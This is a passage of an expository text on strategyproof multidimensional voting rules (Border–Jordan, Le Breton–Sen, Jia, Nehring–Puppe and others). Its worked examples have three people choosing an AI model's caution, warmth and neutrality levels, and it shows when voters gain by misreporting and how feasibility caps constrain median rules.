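Border and Jordan observe that any quadratic preference is separable under a suitable choice of attributes. But the whole group has to use the same attributes, and different people may need different ones. Border and Jordan suggest that, in politics, the attributes that suit a voter reflect how that voter perceives the issues. Redefining attributes can also make some combinations impossible. Suppose we replace the space an answer gives to the left and the space it gives to the right with their total and difference. If the total is 2, the left cannot get 8 more than the right, so the new attributes do not form a product space even though the original two did.

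## Why truthful rules must decide attribute by attribute

If everyone's preferences are separable and single-peaked, Ana, Ben and Chloe can settle caution and warmth by separate votes without giving anyone a reason to lie. They might still want a rule that links the two. People may trust a warm assistant too readily, for instance, so the group could make caution harder to change when the assistant is going to be warm. Suppose it adopts this rule:

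- Warmth is the median of the three reports.
- If warmth comes out at 5 or less, caution is the median too.
- If warmth comes out above 5, caution starts from a default of 6. It moves only if all three want to move it in the same direction, and then only as far as the most reluctant of them wants.

Both ways of voting on caution are strategyproof by themselves, but switching between them based on the warmth result can let a voter gain by lying. If all three report honestly, warmth is 8, so the default applies. Ana and Ben want less caution than 6 but Chloe wants more, so caution stays at 6. Ben can change this by reporting a warmth of 5 instead of 8. The median warmth is then 5, the default no longer applies, and caution falls to 5. Whether Ben benefits from the lie depends on how much he cares about each attribute. The table gives his weighted quadratic loss.

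| Ben's report on warmth | Outcome | Loss with equal weights | Loss if caution counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | (6,8) | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | (5,5) | 18 | 27 |

With equal weights Ben stays honest, and if caution counts double he lies. His ideal point is (2,8) in both cases, and his preferences are separable in both. (Equal weights do not make the rule safe either. If his ideal warmth were 6, he would gain from the lie with either set of weights.)

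### The Border–Jordan theorem

Border and Jordan proved that under every rule of this kind, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. Their theorem covers any number of people and attributes, on scales with no endpoints, where each person has a separable quadratic preference (the weighted loss in the table). A unanimous rule is then strategyproof exactly when it consists of a separate unanimous and strategyproof rule for each attribute, which uses only people's ideal levels of that attribute. They extended the result to all separable star-shaped preferences.

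By the theorem, a unanimous strategyproof rule cannot use information about how strongly people feel about each attribute, even if they report it on their ballots. If Ben cares four times as much about caution as about warmth, the rule cannot give him more say over caution and less over warmth for that reason, though doing so would seem fair. With three people, six numbers fix the rule for caution and six more fix the rule for warmth, so the group can choose only these twelve numbers.

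For a strategyproof rule, unanimity requires only that every combination can win. Suppose the rule picks (6,8) for some set of reports, and Ana's ideal point then changes to (6,8). If the outcome changed when she reported this, she could get (6,8) back by repeating her old report, but strategyproofness rules out gaining from a false report. The outcome must therefore stay the same. We can then change Ben's and Chloe's ideal points to (6,8) in the same way, one at a time. So if a strategyproof rule can ever pick a combination, it picks that combination when everyone likes it best.

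Without that assumption, a strategyproof rule can depend on more than people's ideal points. Suppose caution can only be 4 or 6, and the rule picks 6 if anyone's ideal level is above 5. Someone whose ideal level is exactly 5 finds 4 and 6 equally bad under quadratic loss, so the rule can let that person's answer to another question, such as how much they care about caution, decide between the two. Border and Jordan give an example of this type.

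### Replacing people one at a time

The proof uses people who weight one attribute far more heavily than the other. Suppose some unanimous strategyproof rule chooses caution *c* and warmth *w* for our three people. We then replace Ana with someone who shares her ideal caution of 5, but whose ideal warmth is *w* and who weights warmth 10,000 times as heavily as caution.

The stand-in could get (*c*, *w*) by reporting what Ana reported. That outcome has exactly the warmth the stand-in wants, so her honest report must serve her at least as well. If *c* is three levels away from 5, her honest report can change warmth by at most 0.03, and it cannot move caution further from 5. It also cannot move caution noticeably closer to 5, because Ana would then report what the stand-in reports and get a better level of caution for a tiny change in warmth. Making the weights more lopsided shrinks these margins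 as far as we like. Caution therefore stays at *c*, unless it jumps to the level equally far from 5 on the other side, which Border and Jordan rule out by a further argument.

After we replace Ben and Chloe in the same way, all three people want warmth *w*, and caution is still *c*. Border and Jordan show in a separate result that the outcome on each attribute always lies between the lowest and highest ideal levels, so when everyone wants the same warmth, they get it. This leaves a vote on caution alone, with ideal levels 5, 2 and 9.

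That vote must also have the same result whatever level of warmth the three agree on. The rule with the default doesn't meet this requirement. With ideal caution levels of 5, 2 and 9, it sets caution to 6 if everyone wants warmth 6, but to 5 if everyone wants warmth 5. If the three change their reports on warmth from 6 to 5 one at a time, caution must fall when one of them changes. Suppose that person cares about almost nothing but caution. If it is Ben, who wants less caution, he will report warmth 5 even when he would like 6. If it is Chloe, who wants more, she will report 6 even when she would like 5. So under a truthful rule, the result on caution depends only on the ideal levels of caution, and the same argument works for warmth.

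### Wider classes of preferences

A wider class of preferences makes it easier to prove that all strategyproof rules decide attribute by attribute, because a rule must be strategyproof for more kinds of voters and fewer rules meet that condition. But it also makes it harder to prove that the rules that do decide this way are strategyproof. Both conclusions hold for multidimensional single-peaked preferences, and the first follows from the 1993 result of Barberà and colleagues on generalized median voter schemes.

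Some people in this class rank the levels of caution differently as warmth changes, so they have no single ranking to give a separate rule for caution, but the rule can work without one. Chatterji and Zeng explain that the 1993 result combines two facts: a strategyproof rule on this class uses only people's ideal points, and a rule that uses only ideal points decides each attribute separately.

Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, put these results into one framework. They describe each outcome by its properties, such as having a caution of at least 6, and treat each property and its negation together as one issue. Eleven levels of caution give ten issues, and so do eleven levels of warmth. A person votes for a property if their ideal point has it. They define single-peaked preferences for any set of outcomes in which some lie between others. If the class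 of such preferences is rich enough, any strategyproof rule that meets a weak condition they call voter sovereignty has to settle each issue by a separate vote.

Their framework even covers the unrestricted preferences of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, where no outcome lies between two others. Each outcome then has two properties, "is this outcome" and "is not this outcome". If three people have three different favorites, a majority votes against each outcome, so the separate votes rule out all of them.

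### What a rich class adds

Le Breton and Sen prove that if preferences are separable and have no ties, and the class of possible preferences is rich, then every strategyproof rule is decomposable, meaning that it splits into one rule per attribute. Their result does not require preferences to be single-peaked.

An example with two on/off attributes shows why they need the proviso. Suppose the three people decide by majority whether the assistant makes jokes. Swearing also needs a majority if the assistant makes jokes, but needs all three votes if it doesn't. Ana wants both, Ben wants swearing but no jokes, and Chloe wants neither. If all three vote honestly, the assistant does neither. If Ben votes for jokes instead, jokes pass with two votes, so swearing needs only a majority and the assistant does both.

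Ben therefore chooses between neither and both. He prefers neither and votes honestly if jokes matter more to him, but prefers both and lies if swearing matters more. Suppose the organizers know that everyone cares more about jokes than about swearing. The rule is then strategyproof, because a person can change the way the group votes on swearing only by causing the result on jokes that they like less. Yet the rule does not split, since a vote on jokes can decide whether the assistant swears.

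A rich class excludes this by including people who rank the attributes differently in importance. As Chatterji and Zeng loosely describe it, Le Breton and Sen require enough lexicographic preferences, in which a person compares two assistants on one attribute first and looks at the next only to break a tie. Such preferences are the extreme form of the lopsided weights in Border and Jordan's proof. The condition is easy to accept for AI behavior because organizers could hardly know that everyone puts the same attribute first, and people might lie if asked.

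A truthful rule that decides each attribute separately may still be a bad rule. Separable preferences allow any ranking of the levels of caution, so with three or more levels the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to caution by itself. The group can then do no better than to let one person decide caution and perhaps another decide warmth. Taking the median vote on each attribute is truthful only if preferences are also single-peaked on each attribute. Attributes that are only on or off avoid this problem.

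### When everyone weights the attributes equally

Euclidean preferences depend only on straight-line distance, so everyone gives a level of caution the same weight as a level of warmth. The stand-ins used in Border and Jordan's proof therefore do not exist. The theorem also fails, and Border and Jordan give a rule for two people as a counterexample.

A wedge has its tip at Ana's ideal point, (5,5). One edge runs straight toward more caution, and the other runs along the diagonal on which caution and warmth rise equally. The wedge contains every point (5 + *s*, 5 + *t*) with 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *s*. The outcome is the point in the wedge that Ben likes best. If his ideal point is (5,9), the outcome is (7,7), the nearest point in the wedge. Both people want a caution of 5, but they get 7 because they disagree about warmth.

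Still, neither can gain by lying. Ben gets his favorite point in a wedge that his report does not affect. Ana also gets her favorite point in a wedge that her report does not affect, because of a general fact about cones that Jia (2026) also uses in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*. Wherever the two ideal points lie, Ben's favorite point in Ana's wedge is also Ana's favorite point in a second wedge, which is 135 degrees wide and has its tip at Ben's ideal point.

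The rule is no longer strategyproof once weights can differ. If Ana counts caution double, her loss at (7,7) is 12. She can report (5,7) to move the outcome to (6,8), where her loss is 11. With equal weights, the same lie would raise her loss from 8 to 10.

No other choice of axes splits the cone rule into separate votes. Some rules split under Euclidean preferences, but along axes other than the attributes themselves. Rotating the axes doesn't change Euclidean distances, so Ana, Ben and Chloe could take medians of the sum of caution and warmth and of the difference between them. With their usual ideal points, the sums are 10, 10 and 18, and caution minus warmth is 0, −6 and 0. The medians are 10 and 0, which gives (5,5) instead of the (5,8) chosen by the ordinary coordinate-wise median. Both rules are strategyproof.

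### Jia's theorem

Jia found conditions that bring back separate votes for Euclidean preferences. Besides strategyproofness, there are four:

1. Anonymity: exchanging people's reports never changes the outcome.
2. Unanimity, as defined earlier.
3. Translation equivariance: if everyone's ideal point shifts by the same amount in the same direction, so does the outcome.
4. Bounded individual influence: once the others have reported, one person can reach only outcomes within some finite distance, however extreme their report.

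For three or more people and any number of attributes, a rule with no randomness meets all these conditions exactly when it chooses the outcome separately on each of a set of perpendicular axes, which are the same for all reports. Each axis has a fixed rank, such as second lowest, and the outcome on that axis is the reported position with that rank. The rank can't be the lowest or highest, so with three people it must be the median.

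The cone rule violates anonymity. It also violates bounded influence, because Ben can pull the outcome as far as he likes in some directions. A rule that always picks the lowest report violates bounded influence too. Translation equivariance rules out phantom votes. In Jia's example, the outcome is the median of five people's reports and two phantom votes at 0. Reports of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 2. If all five reports fall by 3, the outcome should also fall by 3, to −1, but it is 0.

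Jia defends translation equivariance as natural where no location is special. That suits a group choosing where to build on an empty plain better than a group that wants a default level of caution. The theorem also assumes that the scales extend without limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, each person's influence is bounded, and shifting everyone's position by the same amount can push some positions off the scale.

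With only two attributes, translation equivariance and bounded influence are unnecessary if we allow phantoms. Jia recounts that Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule on the plane is a generalized coordinate-wise median. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken added in 1993 that unanimity guarantees continuity on the plane, and Jia extends their result to any number of attributes. It is still an open question which rules satisfy the remaining conditions with three or more attributes if we drop translation equivariance and bounded influence.

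Jia's proof uses a person's option set, the set of outcomes they can reach once the others have reported. Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton (2012) had used the same tool in *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* to study misreporting by groups. Chloe's option set is a rectangle under the ordinary median, and Ben's is a wedge under the cone rule. Jia fixes the reports of all but two people and shows that there is exactly one outcome that either of the two can secure by reporting it, whatever the other reports. The outcomes for different fixed reports define a rule for the remaining people, and this rule's option sets must be boxes with perpendicular sides. Jia then shows that all the boxes share the same axes and that putting the two people back raises every rank by one. For example, the median of three, which has rank 2, becomes the median of five, which has rank 3.

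The Euclidean exception is probably of little use for AI behavior. A group that adopted the cone rule would have to know that every member gives one level of caution exactly the same weight as one level of warmth. If it cannot know that, Border and Jordan's theorem applies.

### Which classes of preferences fit exactly

Chatterji and Zeng asked which classes of preferences make "strategyproof" and "decided attribute by attribute" amount to the same thing. They assume finitely many levels and no ties, and require two things of a class:

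- Every unanimous strategyproof rule splits into unanimous strategyproof rules for the separate attributes.
- Any such rules for the separate attributes, put together, make a strategyproof rule.

If a person's ranking of the levels of caution depends on the level of warmth, they still need a single ranking to submit to the separate rule for caution. Chatterji and Zeng use the ranking the person has when every other attribute is at its ideal level.

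The first requirement needs a large class of preferences, while the second needs a restricted one. If people may have any preferences, every unanimous strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which splits trivially. But the second requirement fails, because Ana can have a reason to lie even if she alone decides caution and Ben alone decides warmth. She will always report honestly only if her ideal level of caution is best for her at every level of warmth Ben might choose. The second requirement therefore allows only top-separable preferences.

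Their theorem says that a rich class meets both requirements exactly when it contains enough different rankings of each attribute's levels and all its preferences are multidimensional hybrid, with the same two thresholds on each attribute for everyone. Le Breton and Sen use "rich" differently. Here, every combination of levels must be somebody's ideal point, and the class must include two separable preferences that are exact opposites. It must also be possible to move between any two preferences by small changes, without reversing the order of a given pair of outcomes more often than necessary.

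The thresholds determine how much power the group can share. If the two thresholds for caution coincide, the whole family of median rules is available. If they are 3 and 9, one person decides caution whenever their ideal level is anywhere from 3 to 9. If Ana is that person, the rule chooses her ideal level of 5 whatever Ben and Chloe report. If her ideal level were 1, the others could raise caution, but not above 3.

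For the class of all top-separable preferences, where the thresholds lie at the ends of every scale, each attribute with three or more levels has a dictator, though different people can dictate different attributes. Le Breton and Sen proved that if the class is any larger, one person must dictate every attribute. Border and Jordan found the same result for quadratic preferences with slight interactions.

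## When the best level of one attribute depends on another

The medians put the assistant at (5,8). Ana, whose ideal point is (5,5), gets the caution she wants in an assistant that is three levels too warm. With separable preferences she could do nothing about this. But suppose that excess warmth makes her want less caution, perhaps because she finds very friendly refusals patronizing. Let *a* be the deviation of caution from her ideal level and *b* the deviation of warmth. Her loss is

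*a*² + *ab* + *b*².

The product term now has the opposite sign from the earlier example, so Ana wants a warmer assistant to be less cautious rather than more. At warmth 8 her loss is *a*² + 3*a* + 9, which is smallest at *a* = −1.5, so she prefers caution 3.5. Ben reports 2 and Chloe reports 9, so Ana can get any caution level between those by reporting it.

| Ana's report on caution | Outcome | Her loss | Her loss without the *ab* term |
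|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | (5,8) | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | (4,8) | 7 | 10 |
| 3.5 | (3.5,8) | 6.75 | 11.25 |
| 3 | (3,8) | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | (2,8) | 9 | 18 |

Reporting 3.5 saves her a quarter of her loss. If her preferences were separable, the same lie would cost her 2.25.

Ana now has to guess how the others will vote. If Ben's ideal warmth were 2, the median warmth would be 5, and an honest vote would give Ana her ideal point. Reporting 3.5 would then raise her loss from 0 to 2.25. Her lie also moves caution closer to what Ben wants and further from what Chloe wants. Chloe can't offset this by voting even higher, because the median doesn't depend on how far above it her vote is.

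### Asking Ana about the interaction

It is tempting to blame the ballot. It has room for one level of caution, and Ana's answer depends on the warmth.

The group could vote on warmth first, announce the result, and then vote on caution. This works in the example, where warmth comes out at 8 and Ana can then honestly ask for caution 3.5. But a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting in the first vote. Suppose Ben's ideal point were (9,2) and Chloe's (9,9), and both had separable preferences. Ana would know that caution would be 9, and at that level she prefers a warmth of 3 to a warmth of 5. Voting honestly on warmth would give her (9,5), with a loss of 16, while reporting 3 would give her (9,3), with a loss of 12.

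People could instead report their whole loss function and let the rule adjust for them. Ana would report her ideal point and her interaction, and the rule would set caution to 3.5 because warmth is 8, so she would no longer need to lie. But Ben's vote on warmth would now affect caution too. With Ana's and Chloe's reports fixed, he can choose any warmth from 5 to 9, and each extra level of warmth lowers caution by half a level. Ben would like less caution than 3.5. If he weights the attributes equally, these are his options.

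| Ben's report on warmth | Outcome | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | (3.5,8) | 2.25 |
| 8.6 | (3.2,8.6) | 1.80 |
| 9 | (3,9) | 2.00 |

Protecting Ana from the need to misreport lets Ben gain by lying, even though his own preferences are separable.

### Border and Jordan's impossibility result

Border and Jordan prove that no cleverer rule avoids this. With two attributes, a quadratic loss has the form

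*αa*² + 2*γab* + *βb*²,

where *α* and *β* are positive and *γ*² is less than *αβ*, so that the ideal point really is best. Preferences are separable when *γ* is zero. Their Proposition 7.3 takes any positive bound on the size of *γ*, however small, and lets each person have any quadratic loss within it. Every unanimous strategyproof rule is then dictatorial. The result holds for any number of attributes above one, on scales without endpoints.

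The proof generalizes the example of Ana and Ben. By the theorem of the previous section, a unanimous and strategyproof rule must decide each attribute separately when everyone reports separable preferences. Border and Jordan show that if the rule isn't dictatorial, the other reports can be fixed so that one person controls some attribute over a range of levels and a different person controls another. Under the medians, Ana controls caution from 2 to 9 and Ben controls warmth from 5 to 9.

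Reporting an interaction cannot get Ana any outcome that she could not get by reporting separable preferences. If it could, someone with separable preferences whose ideal point was that outcome would not get it by reporting honestly. They would gain by pretending to have the interaction, so the rule would not be strategyproof. Ana's options are therefore the same as before, and a strategyproof rule must give her the best of them when she reports honestly. To do that, the rule must adjust caution to whatever warmth Ben chooses.

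This link between the attributes, however weak, lets Ben manipulate the rule. Ana's loss can be written as *a*² + 2*eab* + *b*², with *e* = 0.5 in the example. If Ben overstates his ideal warmth by a small amount *t*, caution falls by *et*. Caution was 3 − 3*e* levels too high for him, so this lowers his loss by roughly 6*e*(1 − *e*)*t*, while the excess warmth adds only *t*². For any *e* between 0 and 1, the reduction is larger than the increase when *t* is small enough. At *e* = 0.1, Ben's best exaggeration is about 0.27 of a level.

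The argument applies to every voting rule except a dictatorship. If Ana alone decides both attributes, she gets her ideal point, so it doesn't matter that her best level of one attribute depends on the other, and nobody else can change warmth in order to shift caution.

An earlier theorem by Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein also showed that the rule must be a dictatorship, but it covered smooth rules and a larger class of preferences. Border and Jordan do not assume smoothness, which matters here because medians are not smooth.

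A group can still avoid dictatorship by giving up unanimity. It could use one slider that raises caution and warmth together, from (0,0) to (10,10), and take the median position people vote for. Along any straight line, a quadratic loss falls to a single lowest point and then rises, so everyone's preferences about the slider are single-peaked, with or without interactions. Ana would choose 5. If Ben and Chloe weight the attributes equally, they would choose 5 and 9, and the outcome would be (5,5). But the group could never have (2,8), even if all three came to want it. Gershkov and colleagues cite results by Zhou and by Barberà and Matthew Jackson showing that, for a larger class of preferences, the possible outcomes have to form a one-dimensional set of this kind.

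### Which interactions are harmless

The medians are strategyproof for multidimensional single-peaked preferences, which allow interactions between attributes. This does not contradict Border and Jordan, because under these interactions a person's best level of one attribute stays the same when another attribute changes. In a quadratic loss, any interaction makes that best level change. With the loss *a*² + 2*eab* + *b*², Ana's best level of caution at warmth *w* is 5 − *e*(*w* − 5), which depends on *w* unless *e* is zero.

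Le Breton and Sen locate the boundary for a different setting. Their outcomes form a product space and their preferences are strict rankings, without ties. They show that no class larger than the top-separable one admits a strategyproof rule that is not dictatorial. "Larger" here means that the class contains every top-separable ranking and at least one other. (As with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, trivial rules such as always choosing the same combination don't count.)

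Neither theorem implies the other. Le Breton and Sen start from a large class, in which people may rank the levels below their favorite in any order, and show that it cannot be enlarged. The quadratic class is far smaller and more regular, but it includes some preferences in which the best level of one attribute depends on the level of another.

The boundary is there because of the rule that lets Ana decide caution and Ben decide warmth. Under this rule, each is always honest only if their ideal level of their own attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. Le Breton and Sen found that this condition is also sufficient, as Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999) recount in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*. Ana's favorite warmth may change with caution, for instance, because she has no say over warmth. If either person might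 be given either attribute, then each person's ideal level of each attribute must stay the same whatever the level of the other, which is top-separability.

The medians share power more widely but are strategyproof for fewer kinds of preferences. According to Gershkov and colleagues, the 1993 paper on generalized median voter schemes also showed that its class of preferences is as large as possible, because anyone with a preference outside it would have a reason to lie under some rule in the median family. A particular rule may be strategyproof for a larger class. For each such rule, Barberà and colleagues characterize the preferences under which nobody can gain by lying, which depend on how the rule distributes power. An interaction between attributes in someone's preferences can therefore be harmless when that person has little influence but give them a reason to lie when they have more.

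The hybrid class of Chatterji and Zeng lies in between. The table shows what remains possible when attributes have three or more levels and the class contains enough preferences of the kind described.

| What may change with the other attributes | Class of preferences | Unanimous strategyproof rules |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking of levels on opposite sides of the ideal | Multidimensional single-peaked | The whole median family |
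| Also the ranking of levels between two thresholds | Multidimensional hybrid | Median rules in which one person decides between the thresholds |
| The ranking of all levels except the ideal | Top-separable | One dictator for each attribute |
| The ideal level itself | Anything larger than top-separable | One dictator for everything |

When attributes are only on or off, no interaction between them is harmless, except in cases of indifference. Suppose Ana thinks an answer to a medical question should carry a warning or refer the user to a doctor, but not both. She likes a warning alone best, then a referral alone, then both, then neither. Ben wants both, and Chloe wants only the referral. If each attribute needs a majority and Ana votes honestly, the assistant does both. If she votes against the warning, even though she favors it, the assistant gives only the referral, which she prefers to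 both.

Chatterji and Zeng open with a similar case, a club that would rather admit one candidate than none but may not want to admit them all. If each candidate is a separate yes-or-no decision, these preferences fall outside even the hybrid class, because whether the club wants a candidate depends on who else gets in. The weaker conditions therefore help with scales such as caution and warmth, but hardly at all with a list of features to switch on or off.

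### How much a lie is worth

Border and Jordan's theorem has the same conclusion whether the interaction is large or tiny, but Ana's incentive to lie depends on the interaction's size. If her loss is *a*² + 2*eab* + *b*² and warmth is off by *b*, an honest vote that brings her ideal caution leaves her with a loss of *b*². Her best lie shifts caution by −*eb* and lowers her loss to (1 − *e*²)*b*², so lying removes a fraction *e*² of her loss.

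| *e* | Caution Ana would report at warmth 8 | Her loss after the lie (9 if honest) | Share of her loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.85 | 8.98 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.91 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 8.44 | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.75 | 25% |

With this loss function, *e*² is the largest share of her loss that she can avoid by lying under any rule in the median family, whatever the others report. If an honest vote does not produce her ideal level of caution, all the levels she can bring about are on one side of that ideal, and lying helps her less or not at all.

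Averaging gives people a strong reason to lie even when nobody's preferences interact. When the group took the mean on both attributes, Ben could cut his loss by about 35 percent by reporting caution 0 instead of 2. Medians with an interaction of 0.1 are far less vulnerable to lying, although neither rule is strategyproof.

Uncertainty further weakens the temptation to misreport. If Ana's report settles caution and she does not know what warmth will be, her best report depends on the average deviation she expects. If she thinks warmth 2 and warmth 8 are equally likely, that average is zero and she does best by reporting honestly.

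A rule can fail exact strategyproofness and still satisfy an approximate version, under which nobody can gain more than some small amount by misreporting their preferences. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this version. For a group choosing a rule, the approximate version is probably more useful, since few people will study the other votes to reduce their loss by 1 percent.

A lie that gains the liar little can still harm someone else much more. Ana's gain shrinks with the square of *e*, but the shift in caution shrinks only in proportion to *e*. At *e* = 0.1, she moves caution from 5 to 4.7 and reduces her loss by 0.09. If Chloe weights the attributes equally, her loss rises by 2.49, from 17 to 19.49, which is more than 27 times Ana's gain. Ben's loss falls by 1.71. An organizer who tolerates small incentives to lie is relying on people not to act on them.

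### Voting on the sum and the difference

Some interactions disappear if the group votes on different attributes. Suppose all three people have Ana's loss function, each around their own ideal point. It can be rewritten as

*a*² + *ab* + *b*² = ¾(*a* + *b*)² + ¼(*a* − *b*)².

The right-hand side has no product term. Everyone's preferences are separable and single-peaked in the sum of caution and warmth and the difference between them, so the group can take the median of each. As in the Euclidean case, the median sum is 10 and the median difference is 0, which gives (5,5), and nobody can gain by misreporting. Ben could only raise the median sum, which would make the result worse for him, and he can't change the median difference because the other two agree on it. Chloe can't raise the median sum because the other two both report 10.

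Ana gets her ideal point this way, but Chloe's loss rises from 21 at (5,8) to 48 at (5,5). Whoever decides which attributes go on the ballot has considerable influence over the result.

This works even if the attributes interact differently for different people. Any loss of the form *a*² + 2*eab* + *b*² separates into the sum and the difference, so Ana could have *e* = 0.5, Ben 0 and Chloe −0.5. Gershkov and colleagues study another family of preferences, based on distances that range from the sum of the errors on each attribute to nearly the larger error alone. They find that for two attributes and any of these distances except the Euclidean one, medians are strategyproof on the original attributes and on their sum and difference, but on no other pair of axes. People can keep private which distance they use.

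The method does require a pair of axes that suits everyone, and a voter who weights the attributes unequally can make that impossible. Suppose Ben has no interaction but counts warmth four times as heavily as caution, so that his loss is (*c* − 2)² + 4(*w* − 8)². He has no reason to lie in a vote on the original attributes. Voting on the sum and the difference instead removes Ana's interaction but creates one for Ben, so he can gain by lying. If he reports honestly, the outcome is (5,5) and his loss is 45. If he reports (3.8,9.8), the median sum rises to 13.6 and the median difference stays at 0, so the outcome is (6.8,6.8) and his loss falls to 28.8.

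Other axes don't help once Chloe, with no interaction and equal weights, joins them. Let the two axes point in the directions (*x*₁, *x*₂) and (*y*₁, *y*₂). A person's loss has no product term along them under these conditions:

- for Chloe, *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = 0
- for Ben, *x*₁*y*₁ + 4*x*₂*y*₂ = 0
- for Ana, *x*₁*y*₁ + ½(*x*₁*y*₂ + *x*₂*y*₁) + *x*₂*y*₂ = 0

Chloe's and Ben's conditions can both hold only if *x*₁*y*₁ and *x*₂*y*₂ are zero, so the axes must be caution and warmth themselves. Those axes fail Ana's condition. Gershkov and colleagues use this reasoning to recover a version of Border and Jordan's result. If there are more people than attributes and each person may have any quadratic preference, no unanimous rule that treats everyone alike is strategyproof.

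Border and Jordan ended their paper by asking what causes the dictatorship. It might be that different people need different axes, or that the rule has to work for whatever axes people turn out to have. Differences between people are not enough to cause it. Any two quadratic losses share a pair of axes. For Ana and Ben, warmth rises by about 0.15 per level of caution along one shared axis and falls by about 1.65 along the other. If the organizers knew both loss functions and only the ideal points were private, they could let Ana choose the position along one axis and Ben the position along the other. Neither would have a reason to lie and neither would be a dictator, though Chloe would have no say. The organizers would have to learn the loss functions from some source other than the ballot, because Ana and Ben could misreport those too.

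## When some combinations of attributes cannot be built

The coordinate-wise median decides each attribute by a separate vote, so it can select a combination that the developer cannot build. This can happen even when nobody's preferences link one attribute to another.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on caution, warmth and political neutrality, and each level of an attribute above 0 takes one unit of training effort. The developer has ten units, so the three levels can total at most 10. The voters have new ideal points in the examples below. Each voter's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the chosen levels and that voter's ideal levels, with equal weights.

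### Feasible requests with an infeasible result

| | Caution | Warmth | Neutrality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ben | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Each person asks for an assistant that the developer can build, but the medians call for 15 units of effort.

A cap on the total of only two attributes cannot make the combination of their medians infeasible. Suppose the group votes only on caution and warmth, which can total at most 10, and the medians are *c* and *w*. A majority wants caution of at least *c*, and a majority wants warmth of at least *w*. Any two majorities share a member, so at least one person wants both. That person's ideal point is feasible, so its caution and warmth total at most 10, and *c* + *w* cannot exceed that total.

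With three attributes, each has its own majority, and there may be no voter who belongs to all three. In the table, Ben and Chloe want caution 5, Ana and Chloe want warmth 5, and Ana and Ben want neutrality 5.

The group can respect the cap by requiring more votes for any increase. Barberà and colleagues showed in 1998 that if *n* people vote on *m* attributes under a cap on the total, and every increase needs *Q* votes, the result is always feasible when *mQ* is greater than (*m* − 1)*n*. With 99 people, an increase needs 50 votes when there are two attributes, 67 when there are three and 90 when there are ten. With three people and three attributes, it needs all three votes, so each attribute is set at the lowest level anyone reports. In the example, the result is (0,0,0), an assistant with none of the three attributes, although everybody would prefer (3,3,3).

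They also describe a less wasteful kind of rule, which picks a box inside the feasible set and requires unanimity to leave it. Our three people could let a majority raise any attribute as far as 3 and require all three votes to go higher. They would then get (3,3,3), which takes nine units.

### Moving the result to the nearest feasible point

Keeping the medians and letting the developer build the closest feasible combination gives people a reason to lie. Suppose Ana's ideal point is (0,5,3), while Ben's is still (5,0,5) and Chloe's (5,5,0). The medians are (5,5,3), which exceed the limit by three units in total. The nearest feasible point is one unit lower on each attribute, so the developer builds (4,4,2).

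| Ana's report on neutrality | Medians | What the developer builds | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | (5,5,3) | (4,4,2) | 18 |
| 4 | (5,5,4) | (3.67,3.67,2.67) | 15.33 |
| 5 | (5,5,5) | (3.33,3.33,3.33) | 14 |

Ana wants no caution at all, but she cannot lower the median for caution. She can instead ask for more neutrality than she wants, which increases the overshoot, so the developer has to cut caution further.

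Cutting in a fixed order is not strategyproof either. Suppose the developer grants the median for caution first, then as much of the median for warmth as the remaining effort allows, and then does the same for neutrality. With the ideal points in the first table, caution and warmth use up all ten units and the result is (5,5,0). Ana, who wants (0,5,5), has a loss of 50. If she instead reports 2 for warmth, three units are left for neutrality and the result is (5,2,3), which lowers her loss to 38.

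Other repairs fail too. Barberà and colleagues consider any feasible set that is bounded and solid, meaning it has no parts as thin as a line or a surface. If preferences are multidimensional single-peaked and everybody's ideal point is feasible, they prove that any strategyproof rule that can produce every feasible combination is a generalized median voter scheme. Such a rule allows no correction afterwards, so its winning coalitions have to guarantee a feasible result. *Voting under constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1997) had already proved a similar theorem for finite sets of alternatives.

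### The intersection property

The coalitions must satisfy the intersection property, and Nehring and Puppe give its simplest version. It concerns sets of demands that the developer cannot meet together but could meet if any one of them were dropped. "Caution at least 5", "warmth at least 5" and "neutrality at least 5" form such a set, because all three together take 15 units and any two take 10. Suppose we pick, for each demand in such a set, a coalition that can win it. The property requires that the coalitions all have a member in common, whichever set and coalitions we pick.

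This is enough to keep the result from meeting all three demands. If it met them, the people who wanted each one would form a winning coalition for it. Some person would belong to all three coalitions, so that person's ideal point would meet all three demands. But ideal points are feasible, and no feasible point meets all three.

The property is also necessary. Suppose three winning coalitions have no member in common. Then each person is missing from at least one of them, and we can give that person a feasible ideal point that meets the other two demands. Every coalition now gets what it demands, and the result is infeasible. The first table is built this way. Ana is missing from the pair that wins on caution, so her ideal point is (0,5,5).

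When everyone's vote counts equally, we can check the property by counting how many people the smallest winning coalition for each demand leaves out. The property holds exactly when these numbers add up to less than the number of voters for every set of conflicting demands. Under majority rule among three people, the smallest winning coalition leaves out one person. The property therefore holds for two conflicting demands, since 1 + 1 = 2 is less than 3, but fails for three, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

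By the same count, the group can safely use majority rule up to level 3 and unanimity above it. If three levels total more than 10, at least one is above 3, so at least one of the three demands needs unanimity, and the sum is at most 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

### When majority voting still works

Nehring and Puppe also found a test for majority rule that doesn't involve coalitions. A set of feasible combinations passes if the coordinate-wise median of every three combinations in it is also feasible. Taking the median on each attribute then gives a feasible result for any odd number of voters. They call such a set a "median space". If some three combinations have an infeasible median, the result is infeasible when three voters have those combinations as their ideal points.

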